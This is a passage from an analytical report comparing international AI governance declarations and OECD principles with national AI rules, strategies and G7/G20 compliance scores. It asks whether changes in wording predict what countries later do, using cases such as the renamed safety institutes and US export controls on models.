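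These reasons were consistent but not very specific. The BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration* quotes Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, as saying it was "difficult to pinpoint" what the government disagreed with. The reasons also fit poorly with the United Kingdom's decision a year later to endorse the New Delhi declaration, which contains less on global governance and doesn't mention national security. Either the stated reasons were incomplete, or the British government had lowered its standard. The government's interest in security may have made the declaration's section on "secure" AI more attractive, but that section covers the security of AI systems, not AI as a threat to a country.

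The US signature in New Delhi is easier to reconcile with the reported objections. The Council of the European Union's copy from 10 February 2026 doesn't contain the words "inclusive", "sustainable", "diversity" or "United Nations". Its nearest reference to environmental harm is to AI's growing demands on "energy, infrastructure, and natural resources". These omissions are the best evidence that American policy affected the wording, but they are circumstantial. India might have avoided these words, without being asked, to secure an American signature, or it might have preferred other words for its own reasons.

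### Three theories of how norms change

Political scientists call shared expectations about proper conduct norms, and they have several theories about why norms change as they spread.

Amitav Acharya argues in *How Ideas Spread* (2004) that when an outside idea reaches a region with its own beliefs and habits, local leaders select the parts that suit them and reshape the rest to fit. He calls this norm localisation. His main example was ASEAN, the association of Southeast Asian states, which adapted ideas about security co-operation to its informal style of diplomacy but resisted humanitarian intervention, which clashed with the group's rule against interfering in members' affairs.

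The New Delhi declaration only partly fits the theory of localisation, which requires an outside norm to be kept in an adapted form. Its drafters opened with a Sanskrit phrase about the welfare of all and organised the text around chakras, but they kept very little of the OECD's wording on accountability or human oversight. The emphasis on access to AI fits the theory better, because it reframes the OECD's "inclusive growth" around the needs of poorer countries.

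At UNESCO, a regional idea entered a global text, which localisation isn't meant to explain. The experts drew on Ubuntu, an African philosophy in which people become fully human through other people, for a passage about human interconnection. During the negotiations, the United Kingdom asked for its source. The wording became more optimistic between the draft, in which the whole "is diminished when others are diminished", and the adopted text, in which it "thrives when all its constituent parts are enabled to thrive".

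In *Rethinking the Life Cycles of International Norms* (2012), Mona Lena Krook and Jacqui True argue that norms are still unfinished as they spread, because people keep arguing about their meaning and linking them to other norms. They developed the argument from UN efforts on gender equality. UNESCO's negotiators had this kind of dispute when Russia asked to replace "gender diversity" with "gender equality" and the others refused.

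This theory fits the OECD's revisions well, since ideas about human control passed from Bletchley Park to the OECD and probably on to the Seoul ministers. But it is hard to disprove, because it predicts that the wording will keep changing without predicting whether the next edit will strengthen or weaken a clause.

Deliberate ambiguity is a narrower explanation. Negotiators who can't agree choose words that each side can read in its own way, and leave the dispute for later. In a clear example from UNESCO's record, one paragraph says that states should respect human rights while considering "local customs and religious traditions", with "due regard" to the precedence of human rights. Russia wanted to delete the references to both customs and precedence. The other governments kept them because they considered the wording a delicate balance and a good compromise. The paragraph doesn't explain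 what a state should do when a custom conflicts with a right, beyond having "due regard" to that precedence.

Not every vague phrase is a compromise of this kind. GPD complained that UNESCO had left "ethical values" and "just" societies undefined, but negotiators may not have tried to define them. Calling an ambiguity deliberate requires evidence that governments disagreed and knew that the wording left the disagreement open. That evidence exists for a few UNESCO clauses but not for the New Delhi sentence on "potential security aspects". Vague wording also doesn't always persuade governments to sign. The Paris statement was vague enough for 58 countries to sign, but the British government's stated complaint was that it wasn't clear enough.

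## Do national rules follow the shared wording?

Most national AI rules cover the same topics as the shared principles, but few reuse their wording. Governments that endorsed the same clause on fairness have written quite different fairness rules, some of which require more than the clause does. The clearest exception is the OECD's definition of an AI system, which the EU and the Council of Europe copied almost word for word.

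### Eleven rulebooks compared

The most detailed comparison comes from Digital Policy Alert (2024), a Swiss-run database of digital regulation. In spring 2024 its analysts examined 11 AI rulebooks: three each from China and the United States, and one each from the EU, Argentina, Brazil, Canada and South Korea. They read every paragraph and tagged each provision by the kind of requirement it contained, using 74 kinds a total of 744 times. Only data protection, non-discrimination, and disclosure of technical documentation about a system appeared in all seven jurisdictions. More than a third of the 74 kinds appeared in only one or two jurisdictions.

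The rulebooks differed greatly in legal force. Giardini, Fischer and Fritz (2024), in *Two AI Transparency Concerns that Governments Should Align On*, explain that the texts from Argentina, Brazil, Canada and South Korea were still bills. The three American documents, which included President Biden's executive order on AI, didn't directly bind companies. The remaining rulebooks were three Chinese regulations, already in force, and the EU's AI Act, which was about to become law. So under these rulebooks, even the three universal requirements bound companies in at most two of the seven jurisdictions.

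In *The Anatomy of AI Rules*, Giardini and Fritz (2024) match each kind of requirement in national AI rules to one of the OECD's five values-based principles. They describe three ways these rules diverge: governments emphasise different principles, use different requirements for the same principle, and write the same requirement differently. They illustrate all three with examples from China and the EU.

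| Layer | China | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Emphasis | Over 30% of requirements concern fairness | 15% concern fairness; over 40% concern accountability |
| Requirements used for fairness | Non-discrimination, data protection, content moderation | Non-discrimination, data protection, human oversight |
| Content of the non-discrimination rules | Generative AI must not produce ethnically discriminatory content; recommendation algorithms must not discriminate on price | A ban on social scoring; checks for biased training data and discrimination in "high-risk" systems |

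China and the EU have different rules on AI discrimination, though both are reasonable readings of the OECD's request that AI actors respect "non-discrimination and equality". A company that filtered ethnic insults out of its chatbot's answers would meet part of China's requirements, but this would do little to show the EU that its hiring software treats women fairly.

Even the universal requirements differ in detail. Brazil's bill called for technical disclosure about every AI system but required little information. The EU limited this duty to high-risk systems and general-purpose models, but listed exactly what companies must disclose and required them to put some of it in a public register.

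Some national texts are also firmer than the principles. The OECD mentions human oversight only as an example of a safeguard, whereas the EU requires it for high-risk systems. Brazil's bill would let people ask about the data, criteria and factors behind a decision, and about the role humans played in it. The OECD's 2024 wording lets a company choose among such items and provide them only "where feasible and useful".

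These results are better evidence of shared topics than of shared wording. The taxonomy in *Handbook for the Mapping of AI Rules* (Fritz and Giardini, 2024) is designed to give one label to similar rules "named differently across legal traditions". Readers can therefore compare a Chinese regulation with an American one, but a match doesn't show that legislators had the OECD in mind. Many countries had laws on data protection and discrimination long before 2019.

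The percentages also depend on how each government divides duties into provisions. The 744 uses average about ten per kind of requirement, but many kinds occur in only one or two jurisdictions, so a single rulebook must often contain the same requirement several times. A government that splits one duty into five short provisions would appear to care more about it than one that states it in a single provision.

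The comparison is also out of date, as the analysts last updated it in June 2024. At least four of the 11 rulebooks have changed status or content since then. South Korea adopted an AI law, and in January 2025 Canada's bill lapsed and President Trump revoked the executive order. The EU amended its AI Act in 2026, according to the law firm White & Case.

Two later studies compare the content of AI rules. *Comparing Apples to Oranges* (2025) compares five laws, bills and orders on 11 features, such as enforcement and sanctions. *Artificial intelligence policy worldwide* (Hilliard, Gulley and colleagues, 2026) compares the uses that AI laws target, their key requirements and their enforcement in seven jurisdictions, including Russia and the United Kingdom. Neither is a new count under the OECD's principles, so the figure of 744 should always be given with its date.

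### How moving a clause changed the statistics

In May 2024, the OECD moved risk management from its safety principle to its accountability principle, and the analysts updated how they matched national requirements to the principles. This raised the share of national requirements under accountability by 8 percentage points to 32%, although no government had changed a rule.

The calculation shows why:

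$$\text{accountability's share} = \frac{\text{uses of requirements matched to accountability}}{\text{uses of all requirements}}$$

National rules determine how often each requirement occurs, and the OECD's headings determine which requirements count toward a principle's share. Giardini and Fritz moved five kinds of requirement to accountability: risk assessment, disclosure, management, monitoring and notification. A rise of 8 points equals about 60 of the 744 uses.

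The effect was larger in countries whose rules focused on risk. Accountability's share rose by 16 points in both Canada and the United States, and safety's share fell by 19 points in Canada.

The ranking of priorities probably changed as well. Fritz and Giardini (2024), in *Governments prioritise different OECD AI Principles*, call accountability a "universally shared priority" and report that it makes up over 30% of requirements in the United States. Without the 16 percentage points added by the new matching, the US share would be roughly half as large. Safety would then probably have ranked above accountability, since it makes up about 20% of requirements in most jurisdictions even after losing its risk requirements.

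The boundary between the accountability and safety principles is somewhat arbitrary. A duty to tell a regulator about a risk now counts under accountability, but a duty to report an incident after the risk has caused harm counts under safety.

Anyone who measures change over time should therefore apply the same set of headings to every year. Comparing the requirements themselves is even safer, because whether a country requires companies to assess risks doesn't depend on where the OECD puts the clause. The same problem could affect the OECD's planned index of implementation if it gives countries a score for each principle.

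### What national AI strategies have in common

In *Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies* (August 2026), Faveri and Bhasin studied national AI strategies, the documents in which governments set out their plans for the technology. They searched for strategies from 205 countries and found that 95 had published one. They excluded strategies that weren't publicly available or weren't in English, which left 74 national strategies and three regional ones. They counted updated strategies separately, so some countries appear more than once.

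Faveri and Bhasin read each strategy for its goals, its approaches to reaching them and its principles, and recorded whether each element was present.

| Element | Type | Strategies out of 74 |
|---|---|---|
| Support for national AI research | Approach | 71 |
| Ethical use of AI | Principle | 68 |
| Building national capacity | Goal | 61 |
| Becoming a leader in AI | Goal | 59 |
| Respect for human dignity | Principle | Fewer than 35 |
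| Encouraging public consultation | Approach | Fewer than 30 |
| Human rights | Goal | 23 |
| National security | Goal | 15 |

The strategies agree on ethics in general but much less on what it requires. Faveri and Bhasin call this pattern "divergence-within-convergence" and warn of "ethics washing", in which a government adopts ethical language without real commitment. The gap between 68 and 23 is striking because the OECD covers human rights, fairness and privacy in the same principle.

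The comparison may also exaggerate the difference. The figure of 23 counts only strategies that have human rights as a goal. A government could instead treat rights as a limit on how it pursues growth, which is closer to how the OECD uses them. Strategies also easily count as covering "ethical use", because the category includes common topics such as privacy, transparency and trust, and a single sentence counts as much as a chapter.

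The study is better evidence that strategies are similar than that they are becoming more similar. It found that convergence accelerated after 2020, but it relied on total counts for each year, which rise and fall with the number of strategies. Eighteen of the 74 strategies are from 2019, and no other year has more than 12. Faveri and Bhasin acknowledge this problem and say percentages would also be misleading, because a year like 2017 has only three strategies. Eight strategies also date from 2017 or 2018, before the OECD had adopted any principles to follow.

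The regional comparisons test whether governments follow a shared text from their own region. African strategies matched the African Union's most closely, perhaps because governments with few AI specialists used the regional text as a template. EU members' strategies matched the European Commission's on economic aims and regulation but paid less attention to diversity and inclusion. The Nordic and Baltic countries shared their regional strategy's ethical commitments but often had different goals and approaches.

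The EU result doesn't clearly show that members followed the Commission, though. The study treats a 2025 Commission plan as the EU's regional strategy, and only five of the 74 national strategies are that recent. The Commission may instead have borrowed from its members' earlier strategies.

Faveri and Bhasin conclude from the Nordic-Baltic case that a regional strategy can be too abstract to make national strategies similar. If they are right, the same probably applies to the OECD principles, which are at least as abstract and have to suit many more countries.

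### What the OECD found about its own adherents

The OECD's five-year report is more optimistic. In 2017, only a few countries had a national AI strategy. By January 2024, 41 of the 46 adherent countries had one and three more were preparing theirs. Italy, South Korea, Lithuania and Türkiye explicitly drew on the principles for their national strategies, and Denmark and Ireland put them into guidelines for the public sector.

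The texts that stay closest to the OECD's wording tend to be the least binding. The OECD describes the British government's 2023 policy paper on AI regulation as directly aligned with its principles, but *Comparing Apples to Oranges* points out that the paper contained no legally binding requirements. Israel's draft policy also adopted non-binding principles based on the OECD's. For the human rights principle, the OECD found that adherents had issued "primarily non-binding guidelines or initiatives" to reduce bias and promote human-centred values.

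A government can restate a principle without changing its wording, but to enforce it, the government has to specify who must do what, which exceptions apply and what the penalties are. Once legislators add these details, little of the original wording may be left. Having to work them out may be why some adherents found the principles hard to put into practice.

The OECD's figures mostly cover policies that promote AI. Adherents reported about 290 initiatives on research and development, 400 on data, computing and other infrastructure, and over 200 on skills and jobs. These add up to more than the total of 850, so some initiatives must have been counted more than once. The report gives no such figures for human rights, transparency, safety or accountability. It supports its findings of progress in these areas with examples.

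Some of the examples are binding. Dutch public authorities must assess the effects of their algorithms on fundamental rights, and Spain has set up an agency to supervise AI. But the examples also include a French law on the transparency of government algorithms from 2016, three years before the Recommendation. France may well satisfy that part of the principles because of the law, but it can't have passed it to implement them.

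The OECD was more critical in places. It found few initiatives to monitor AI's effect on jobs and described mechanisms for evaluating national strategies as "still rare". Governments that don't evaluate their own strategies can hardly tell the OECD whether the principles are working.

### The definition that spread

The OECD's definition of an AI system has spread much further than its clauses on what AI actors should do. In *OECD updates definition of Artificial Intelligence*, CR-online reported on the revised definition of November 2023 and expected the EU to adopt it, which the EU did in its AI Act. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, also used the definition in its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, a treaty adopted on 17 May 2024 (Council of Europe, 2024).

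| Part of the definition | OECD, 2019 | OECD, 2023 | EU AI Act, 2024 | Council of Europe convention, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objectives | "human-defined" | "explicit or implicit" | As OECD, 2023 | As OECD, 2023 |
| Outputs | Predictions, recommendations, decisions | Adds "content" | As OECD, 2023 | As OECD, 2023 |
| Effect | "influencing real or virtual environments" | "can influence physical or virtual environments" | As OECD, 2023 | "may influence" instead of "can influence" |
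| Autonomy | "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" | Systems "vary" in autonomy | Returns to the 2019 phrase | As OECD, 2023 |
| Adaptiveness after deployment | Not mentioned | Systems "vary" in it | Systems "may exhibit" it | As OECD, 2023 |

The convention's change from "can" to "may", visible in the text quoted by *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, probably makes no practical difference. The main sentences of the convention's and the OECD's definitions share 28 of the 30 distinct words that appear in either, an overlap of about 0.93. The Council of Europe therefore stayed closer to the OECD's wording here than the OECD did when it revised its own clause on open datasets, where the same method gives 0.90.

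The EU's edit matters more because it moved autonomy into the main sentence, where it reads as a condition. The OECD describes autonomy in a separate second sentence, as one of the ways AI systems differ from each other. Under the EU's wording, a company could argue that its software is outside the Act because it does nothing without step-by-step human instructions and so has no autonomy. That argument is harder to make under the OECD's wording. Adaptiveness doesn't raise this problem, because a system that "may" adapt doesn't have to.

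The US Congress used the OECD's earlier definition, from 2019, in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020. That definition referred to "human-defined objectives", a phrase the OECD dropped in 2023. Laws that copied the definition don't change automatically when the OECD revises it, so two laws that both borrowed from the OECD can define AI differently. The G20 annex similarly keeps the 2019 wording of the OECD's principles.

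Definitions are probably easier to copy than duties because a definition alone doesn't require anyone to do anything. The EU could accept a broad definition because it put most of its obligations on a narrower group of high-risk systems. Another country could adopt the same definition and regulate every system it covers, or none. A duty to explain decisions, by contrast, costs companies money as soon as it becomes law, which gives them a reason to oppose it or ask for exceptions.

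Governments also gain more from sharing a definition than from sharing duties. If countries define AI differently, a company has to work out separately in each one whether the AI rules apply to its system. EU legislators gave this kind of reason in the preamble to the AI Act, where they wanted a definition closely aligned with international work to provide legal certainty and wide acceptance. A definition is also a complete sentence that drafters can copy, whereas a clause under which "AI actors" should act "as appropriate" needs rewriting before a court could apply it.

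This explanation fits the known cases, but they are few and not independent. EU countries make up a large share of both the OECD's adherents and the Council of Europe's members, so many of the same governments approved the wording more than once. China's three regulations, by contrast, each deal with a particular technology, such as generative AI or recommendation algorithms, so a general definition of an AI system is less necessary. China also endorsed the principles only through the G20, which had left the definition out.

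Copying the definition from a voluntary text into law can also create problems. The OECD (2024), in its page on an explanatory memorandum, describes the definition's goal as establishing what counts as an AI system "for purposes of the recommendation". Little depends on whether a borderline case, such as a simple statistical model, counts as AI under a voluntary text, but under the AI Act the answer can decide whether a company faces a fine.

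## Do wording changes predict what countries do later?

On the evidence so far, wording changes usually don't predict what countries do later. Governments that accepted identical wording later adopted very different rules, and some of the best-known policy shifts began before the matching change in an international text. But there are few cases, and the largest dataset on whether governments keep summit promises contains almost nothing about AI safety.

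### What prediction would require

A wording change predicts national practice only if the practice changes after the wording does, and if the countries that accepted the new wording behave differently from those that didn't.

Suppose ten countries endorse a new clause on testing AI models and ten similar countries don't. Two years later, six of the first ten require such tests, and so do five of the other ten. Knowing who endorsed the clause would barely improve a forecast of which countries require tests, because nearly as many did so without endorsing it. And if four of the six had drafted their laws before endorsing the clause, the endorsement came too late to have prompted those laws.

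Wording can also predict what a country does without causing it. A government may endorse firm wording because it has already decided to pass a law. Its endorsement would then be a useful sign that the law is coming, even though the law would have passed anyway.

Most AI principles have no comparison group. All of UNESCO's members at the time adopted its Recommendation, and the OECD's 2024 edits applied to every adherent on the same day. The few usable comparisons are between OECD adherents and the six countries that had accepted the principles only through the G20, between the countries that signed in Paris and the two that refused, and between China and the governments that signed in Seoul.

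Neither the compliance studies by the G7 and G20 Research Groups nor the study of national strategies by Faveri and Bhasin compares edits to AI principles with what countries did later. Faveri and Bhasin warn that without a clear order of events, an analyst can mistake coincidence for influence, because governments often respond independently to the same problem at the same time.

### How the Research Groups score compliance

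The G7 and G20 Research Groups at the University of Toronto have the closest thing to systematic evidence. Their analysts list the commitments in each summit's texts, choose some as priorities and score each member's compliance with them over roughly the following year. Full compliance scores +1, partial compliance 0 and non-compliance −1. The groups convert the average to a percentage, so +1 becomes 100% and 0 becomes 50%.

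Under the scoring rules in the Global Governance Program's *Compliance Coding Manual for International Institutional Commitments* (2026), a government that fulfils a commitment by chance can still count as complying, because analysts don't have to show that it acted because of the summit. If they find no evidence either way, the government gets −1, which penalises governments that publish little. Action by a state or province can also count, so a Californian AI law could raise the United States' score, even though Congress considered banning most state AI laws in 2025.

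The manual also limits scoring to sentences that count as commitments. Sentences with "commit" or "pledge" count, those with "support" or "should" sometimes count, and those with "welcome" do not. The data therefore miss many of the changes in the wording of AI principles. For example, a declaration that drops safety altogether has no safety commitment to score.

### What the AI scores cover

*G7 AI Governance* (Kirton, 2025) reports average compliance of 92% with four AI commitments that G7 leaders made between 2018 and 2023, compared with 78% for G7 commitments on all subjects. The *2024 G7 Apulia Summit Final Compliance Report* (G7 Research Group, 2025) scores one more AI commitment, and the *2025 G7 Kananaskis Summit Final Compliance Report* (van Nieuwstadt and Goheen, 2026) scores another two. Scores for the G20 appear in the *2021 G20 Rome Summit Final Compliance Report* (Dawe, Dobson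 and Ignatov, 2022) and the *2023 G20 New Delhi Summit Final Compliance Report* (Raina and Batra, 2024).

| Summit | What leaders promised | Score |
|---|---|---|
| G7 Charlevoix, 2018 | Workforce development and retraining | 75% |
| G7 Biarritz, 2019 | Explore ways to share AI research and good practice | 100% |
| G7 Cornwall, 2021 | Rally partners around a human-centric approach | 94% |
| G20 Rome, 2021 | Advance the implementation of the G20 AI Principles | 73% |
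| G7 Hiroshima, 2023 | Have ministers set up the Hiroshima process | 100% |
| G20 New Delhi, 2023 | Promote co-operation and further discussion of AI governance | 100% |
| G7 Apulia, 2024 | Inclusiveness and equal opportunities at work | 94% |
| G7 Kananaskis, 2025 | Keep investing in AI adoption by small firms | 88% |
| G7 Kananaskis, 2025 | Use AI in energy systems and supply chains | 88% |

The G7 scores are high, but none of these G7 commitments involves testing a model, limiting a risk or keeping a human in charge of a decision. The Charlevoix leaders also promised guidance on human intervention in AI decision-making, but the analysts scored the promise about retraining instead. Kirton concludes that governments do at home what their leaders promise at G7 summits. This conclusion goes further than the scores support, because they don't measure whether the promise influenced what governments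 did.

Kirton also found that 21 of 24 AI commitments recognised risks in 2018, but only 8 of 47 did in 2025. The compliance scores cover other subjects, so they can't show whether practice changed with the wording.

The scores for the Rome commitment are only a partial test of the G20 AI Principles. Dawe and Ignatov's team scored governments on the policy areas in Section 2, such as research funding, skills and international co-operation, and on whether they helped small firms, but not on the principles covering safety, transparency or accountability. Argentina got full marks partly for giving grants to 68 "knowledge economy" hubs, which is closer to industrial policy than to responsible AI.

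The Rome scores allow a rough comparison between countries that had accepted the OECD's firmer text and those that had accepted only the G20's. Of the 13 G20 countries that had accepted the OECD text at the time, seven complied fully and six partially, for an average score of 77%. Of the six that had not, China and India complied fully, Indonesia, Russia and Saudi Arabia complied partially, and South Africa did not comply, for an average score of 58%.

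This gap is consistent with the idea that accepting the firmer wording predicts practice, but it depends heavily on South Africa. If South Africa had complied fully, the non-adherents' average would have been 75%. The adherents are also richer on average, which makes it easier for them to fund the research and training that the scoring rewarded.

All 20 members, including China and Russia, complied with the New Delhi pledge because it required so little. A government could comply by joining discussions, regardless of its own AI rules. The evidence for Argentina's compliance included a seminar on AI and web accessibility and a UN resolution that the General Assembly had adopted by consensus.

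### Do firmer verbs and deadlines help?

The Research Groups' larger studies cover all subjects, so they have enough data to compare kinds of wording. Kirton and Rapson's *Raising compliance with G20 commitments* analysed 5,407 scores for 277 commitments made between 2008 and 2018. It classed verbs such as "pledge" and "promise" as highly binding and verbs such as "support" and "urge" as less binding. After controlling for national income and year, it found that compliance was about 12% higher for commitments with highly binding verbs and 15% lower for those with a specific date.

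Rapson and Kirton (2024), in *AI for Global Governance*, repeated the exercise with 7,940 G20 scores and 5,994 G7 scores.

| Feature of a G20 commitment | Effect on compliance |
|---|---|
| Highly binding language | +37% |
| Multi-year timeframe | −37% |
| Specific date | −40% |
| Sum of money | −55% |

These percentages probably refer to odds, as is usual for this type of model. G20 members fully met 54% of commitments, or odds of about 1.17 to 1. Raising those odds by 37% gives 1.61 to 1, or a probability of about 62%. If so, a firmer verb is associated with an increase of about eight percentage points, much less than a reader might expect from the 37% figure.

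The strongest feature that Rapson and Kirton highlight for the G7 was a mention of democracy or human rights. Binding language isn't among the features they highlight. If binding language makes governments act, it's hard to see why it would work in the G20 but not in the G7.

The compliance data mix precision with difficulty, which Abbott and colleagues treat separately, so the results on dates and money don't mean that precise wording is counterproductive. A government that promises to raise a certain sum by 2027 can clearly fail, while one that promises to "promote" investment can nearly always point to something it has done.

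The number of scores also makes the evidence look stronger than it is. Every member gets a separate score for the same sentence, so Kirton and Rapson had 5,407 scores but only 277 different pieces of wording to compare. They don't report adjusting for this. A few well-kept promises with firm verbs could therefore have a large effect on the result.

Wording and all the other factors in the models together explained only about 7% of the variation in compliance in the first study, and 7.3% for the G7 and 8.3% for the G20 in the second. Rapson and Kirton still built a tool that predicted compliance with 88% accuracy for the G7 and 86% for the G20. It used the member's past record, the topic, the host and economic conditions as well as the wording, so its accuracy is weak evidence that wording alone predicts compliance. A simpler model was right 67% of the time. Always predicting full compliance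 for the G7 would have been nearly as accurate, since members fully met 62% of commitments.

Governments may also choose firm verbs for things they already plan to do. Research on climate policy supports this suspicion. Tørstad and Wiborg's *Commitment Ambiguity and Ambition in Climate Pledges* examined all the pledges under the Paris Agreement and found that ambiguous pledges were less ambitious than precise ones. They argue that governments unsure of what they can deliver promise less, because failing in public is damaging. If AI commitments work the same way, a firm verb is more a sign of an existing plan than a cause of later action.

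Kirton and Rapson advise caution about reading their results as causal, but they also recommend strong language as a way to raise compliance. More recently, *G20@20 Review's Recommendations and G20 Compliance* (Kirton, 2026) lists highly binding language among the factors linked to compliance on the economy, energy and gender, but not on digital policy.

### One OECD text, four sets of rules

The European Union, Japan, South Korea and the United States all adhere to the OECD Recommendation. Its 2024 revision applied to all four at once, but their AI rules have little in common.

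| Adherent | Main rules | Latest major change |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | AI Act, with detailed duties and fines | Amended in 2026 |
| South Korea | General AI law | Took effect in January 2026 |
| Japan | Law promoting AI research and use, without penalties for companies | Passed in 2025 |
| United States | No general federal AI law; state laws and executive orders | Pre-release access to models and export controls, June 2026 |

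The OECD's wording was the same for all four, so it can't explain these differences. The four also didn't move in the same direction after the OECD strengthened its wording on safety in May 2024. Over the next two years, South Korea adopted a law with new duties, while the EU and the United States removed or delayed some of theirs.

Kraus (2025) reports in *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* that the European Commission withdrew its proposed directive on AI liability in the first half of 2025. In November 2025, the Commission moved to delay parts of the AI Act. The United States had already dropped President Biden's executive order on AI. South Korea's AI law added duties, but Kraus notes that some commentators considered it "far more innovation-friendly" than the EU's.

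Compliance scores don't reflect differences in countries' AI laws. Scott reports in *G7 France* that France, Germany and the United States have the same average score, 76%, on the 22 G7 digital commitments that analysts have scored, although France and Germany apply the AI Act and the United States has no comparable law.

### Paris and the renamed institutes

The United Kingdom and the United States refused to sign the Paris statement on 11 February 2025. Within days the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. In June the US government turned its AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Judged by these dates alone, the refusals predicted the new names well.

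American policy had already changed, though. Trump revoked the Biden order three weeks before the summit, so the change of president explains both the refusal and the new name better than either explains the other.

The British case is less clear. In January 2025, before the Paris summit, the government published an AI Opportunities Action Plan focused on growth. But the technology minister, Peter Kyle, introduced it by praising British leadership on AI safety, according to *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025). The government elected in 2024 had also promised to regulate the most advanced AI, but had not done so when the paper was written. So British policy was moving towards growth before the summit but had not clearly abandoned safety. The government announced the new name only days after the summit, so it must have planned the change beforehand.

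British practice had never matched the tone of the Bletchley Declaration. The government that hosted the summit preferred to leave AI to existing regulators and, as Ritchie and colleagues point out, did not regulate the development of frontier models. It would therefore have been wrong to predict a British law on frontier AI from the declaration's use of the word "catastrophic".

Some of the institutes' work changed along with their names. Kraus reports that the British institute said it would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech", although the government had pledged in 2023 that the institute would study bias and misinformation. Nine months before the institute's statement, the United Kingdom had accepted an OECD text under which AI actors should manage harmful bias. The American centre took on the task of guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies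 by foreign governments".

Much of the institutes' work continued under the new names. In August 2025 Kraus noted that several of them were testing for AI threats together, and Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* reported in March 2026 that the American centre was still convening their international network. The US government also told federal agencies in April 2025 guidance to prioritise AI that is "safe, secure, and resilient". Two months later, the G7 leaders' statement at Kananaskis left out "safe". The guidance is better evidence of American practice than the G7 statement's wording because it is addressed to the agencies that have to carry it out.

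France changed its position earlier than either country. In 2022 it proposed extending the EU's AI Act to general-purpose models, but by late 2023 it had joined Germany and Italy in opposing binding rules for them and arguing for voluntary self-regulation. Kraus links the reversal to the rise of the French developer Mistral, which raised €105 million in June 2023 and whose co-founders included a former French digital minister.

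At about the same time, all three governments endorsed the Hiroshima code and the Bletchley Declaration. Both texts are voluntary, and a government that prefers self-regulation has good reason to support a voluntary code, so its endorsement doesn't necessarily predict stricter rules. Firm wording in a voluntary text may sometimes substitute for a law rather than lead to one.

### The United States after New Delhi

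In February 2026 the United States endorsed the New Delhi declaration, which mentions neither safety nor risk. Michael Kratsios, who leads the White House science office, said at the summit that his government would "totally reject" global governance of AI. Someone forecasting American policy from the declaration would have expected the government to leave developers alone.

By June the US government was intervening more directly than almost any other. An executive order that month called for a voluntary framework to give the government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which became available again on 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of one of its own models at the government's request. The executive order disclaims any licensing requirement,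 but Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) argues that the resulting system works like one.

The declaration and the June measures don't strictly conflict, because a government can reject international rules and still control its own companies. Brookings reports that Kratsios also called regulatory frameworks a "necessity". That remark, by a national official about national policy, is a better clue to what followed than anything in the declaration.

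The order of events in June also counts against the idea that changes in wording lead to changes in policy. G7 digital ministers warned about AI-assisted cyberattacks and weapons on 29 May, two weeks before the Commerce Department acted. Two weeks is very short for a ministerial statement to change American policy, so both were probably reactions to the same new models. The G7 leaders returned to the word "frontier" at Evian after the export controls.

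### China's rules and China's signatures

China endorsed the Bletchley Declaration in 2023, did not endorse the Seoul ministerial statement in 2024, and endorsed the Paris text in 2025 and the New Delhi text in 2026. Its binding regulations on recommendation algorithms (March 2022), synthetic media (January 2023) and generative AI (August 2023) all took effect before the first AI summit.

China's absence from Seoul therefore doesn't indicate whether it regulates AI. China had already adopted most of its AI rules when it signed in Paris, so signing can't have led to those rules. The 2019 G20 annex preceded them, but the United States endorsed the same annex and adopted no equivalent federal rules, so the annex can't explain the difference between the two countries.

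### Which came first?

The cases support three different accounts of how wording and practice are related.

| Case | Earlier event | Later event | Account it fits best |
|---|---|---|---|
| British institute | Government funds a taskforce, early 2023 | Seoul leaders endorse safety institutes, May 2024 | Practice leads |
| Network of institutes | Seoul leaders call for a network, May 2024 | US announces the network, autumn 2024 | Wording leads |
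| French policy | France opposes binding rules on general-purpose models, late 2023 | Paris statement omits thresholds, February 2025 | Domestic politics |
| American policy, 2025 | New president revokes executive order, January | Refusal in Paris; institute renamed | Domestic politics |
| "Security" for "safety" | British institute renamed, February 2025 | "Secure" without "safe" at Kananaskis and New Delhi | Practice leads |
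| American policy, 2026 | New Delhi declaration, February | Export controls on models, June | None; the declaration was a poor guide |

The network of institutes is the clearest example of practice following wording. The Seoul leaders described it, and it existed within about six months. But the United States both signed the declaration and announced the network, so the text may only have recorded a plan that American officials already had. The OECD's definition of an AI system, which EU legislators copied, is stronger evidence, but a definition alone imposes no duties.

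In some of the other cases, governments acted before the wording changed. Months before Bletchley, the British government put £100 million into the taskforce that became its institute, and the institute had "security" in its name a year before the New Delhi declaration called for "secure" AI. Governments seem to write into declarations what they or their partners are already doing.

Domestic politics explains the largest shifts, including those in France and the United States, but one country's politics can also affect policy in another. In February 2025 Trump threatened tariffs in response to foreign digital rules that harm American companies, and Kraus reports that his administration has lobbied against the implementation of the AI Act. European rules may therefore have loosened partly because of an American election. The explanation is also suspiciously easy to apply, since almost any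 policy change can be linked to something in domestic politics.

These judgments rest on about half a dozen cases, most of which directly involve the United States. The cases are also unusually dramatic. Several adherents told the OECD that they had copied its principles into their guidelines, but this quiet use doesn't make the news the way a president revoking an order does. A list of famous reversals is therefore bound to make wording look less influential than it is.

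In a fairer test, a researcher would choose the clause and the outcome in advance. They could count how many of the 27 countries whose ministers endorsed "meaningful human oversight" in Seoul later passed a law requiring it, then compare them with similar countries that had not endorsed the phrase. Both groups would exclude any country that had drafted such a law before May 2024. This would remove the five EU members from the endorsing group, because EU legislators had already agreed the oversight rules in the AI Act. The remaining 22 endorsing countries would be enough to detect a large effect but probably not a small one.
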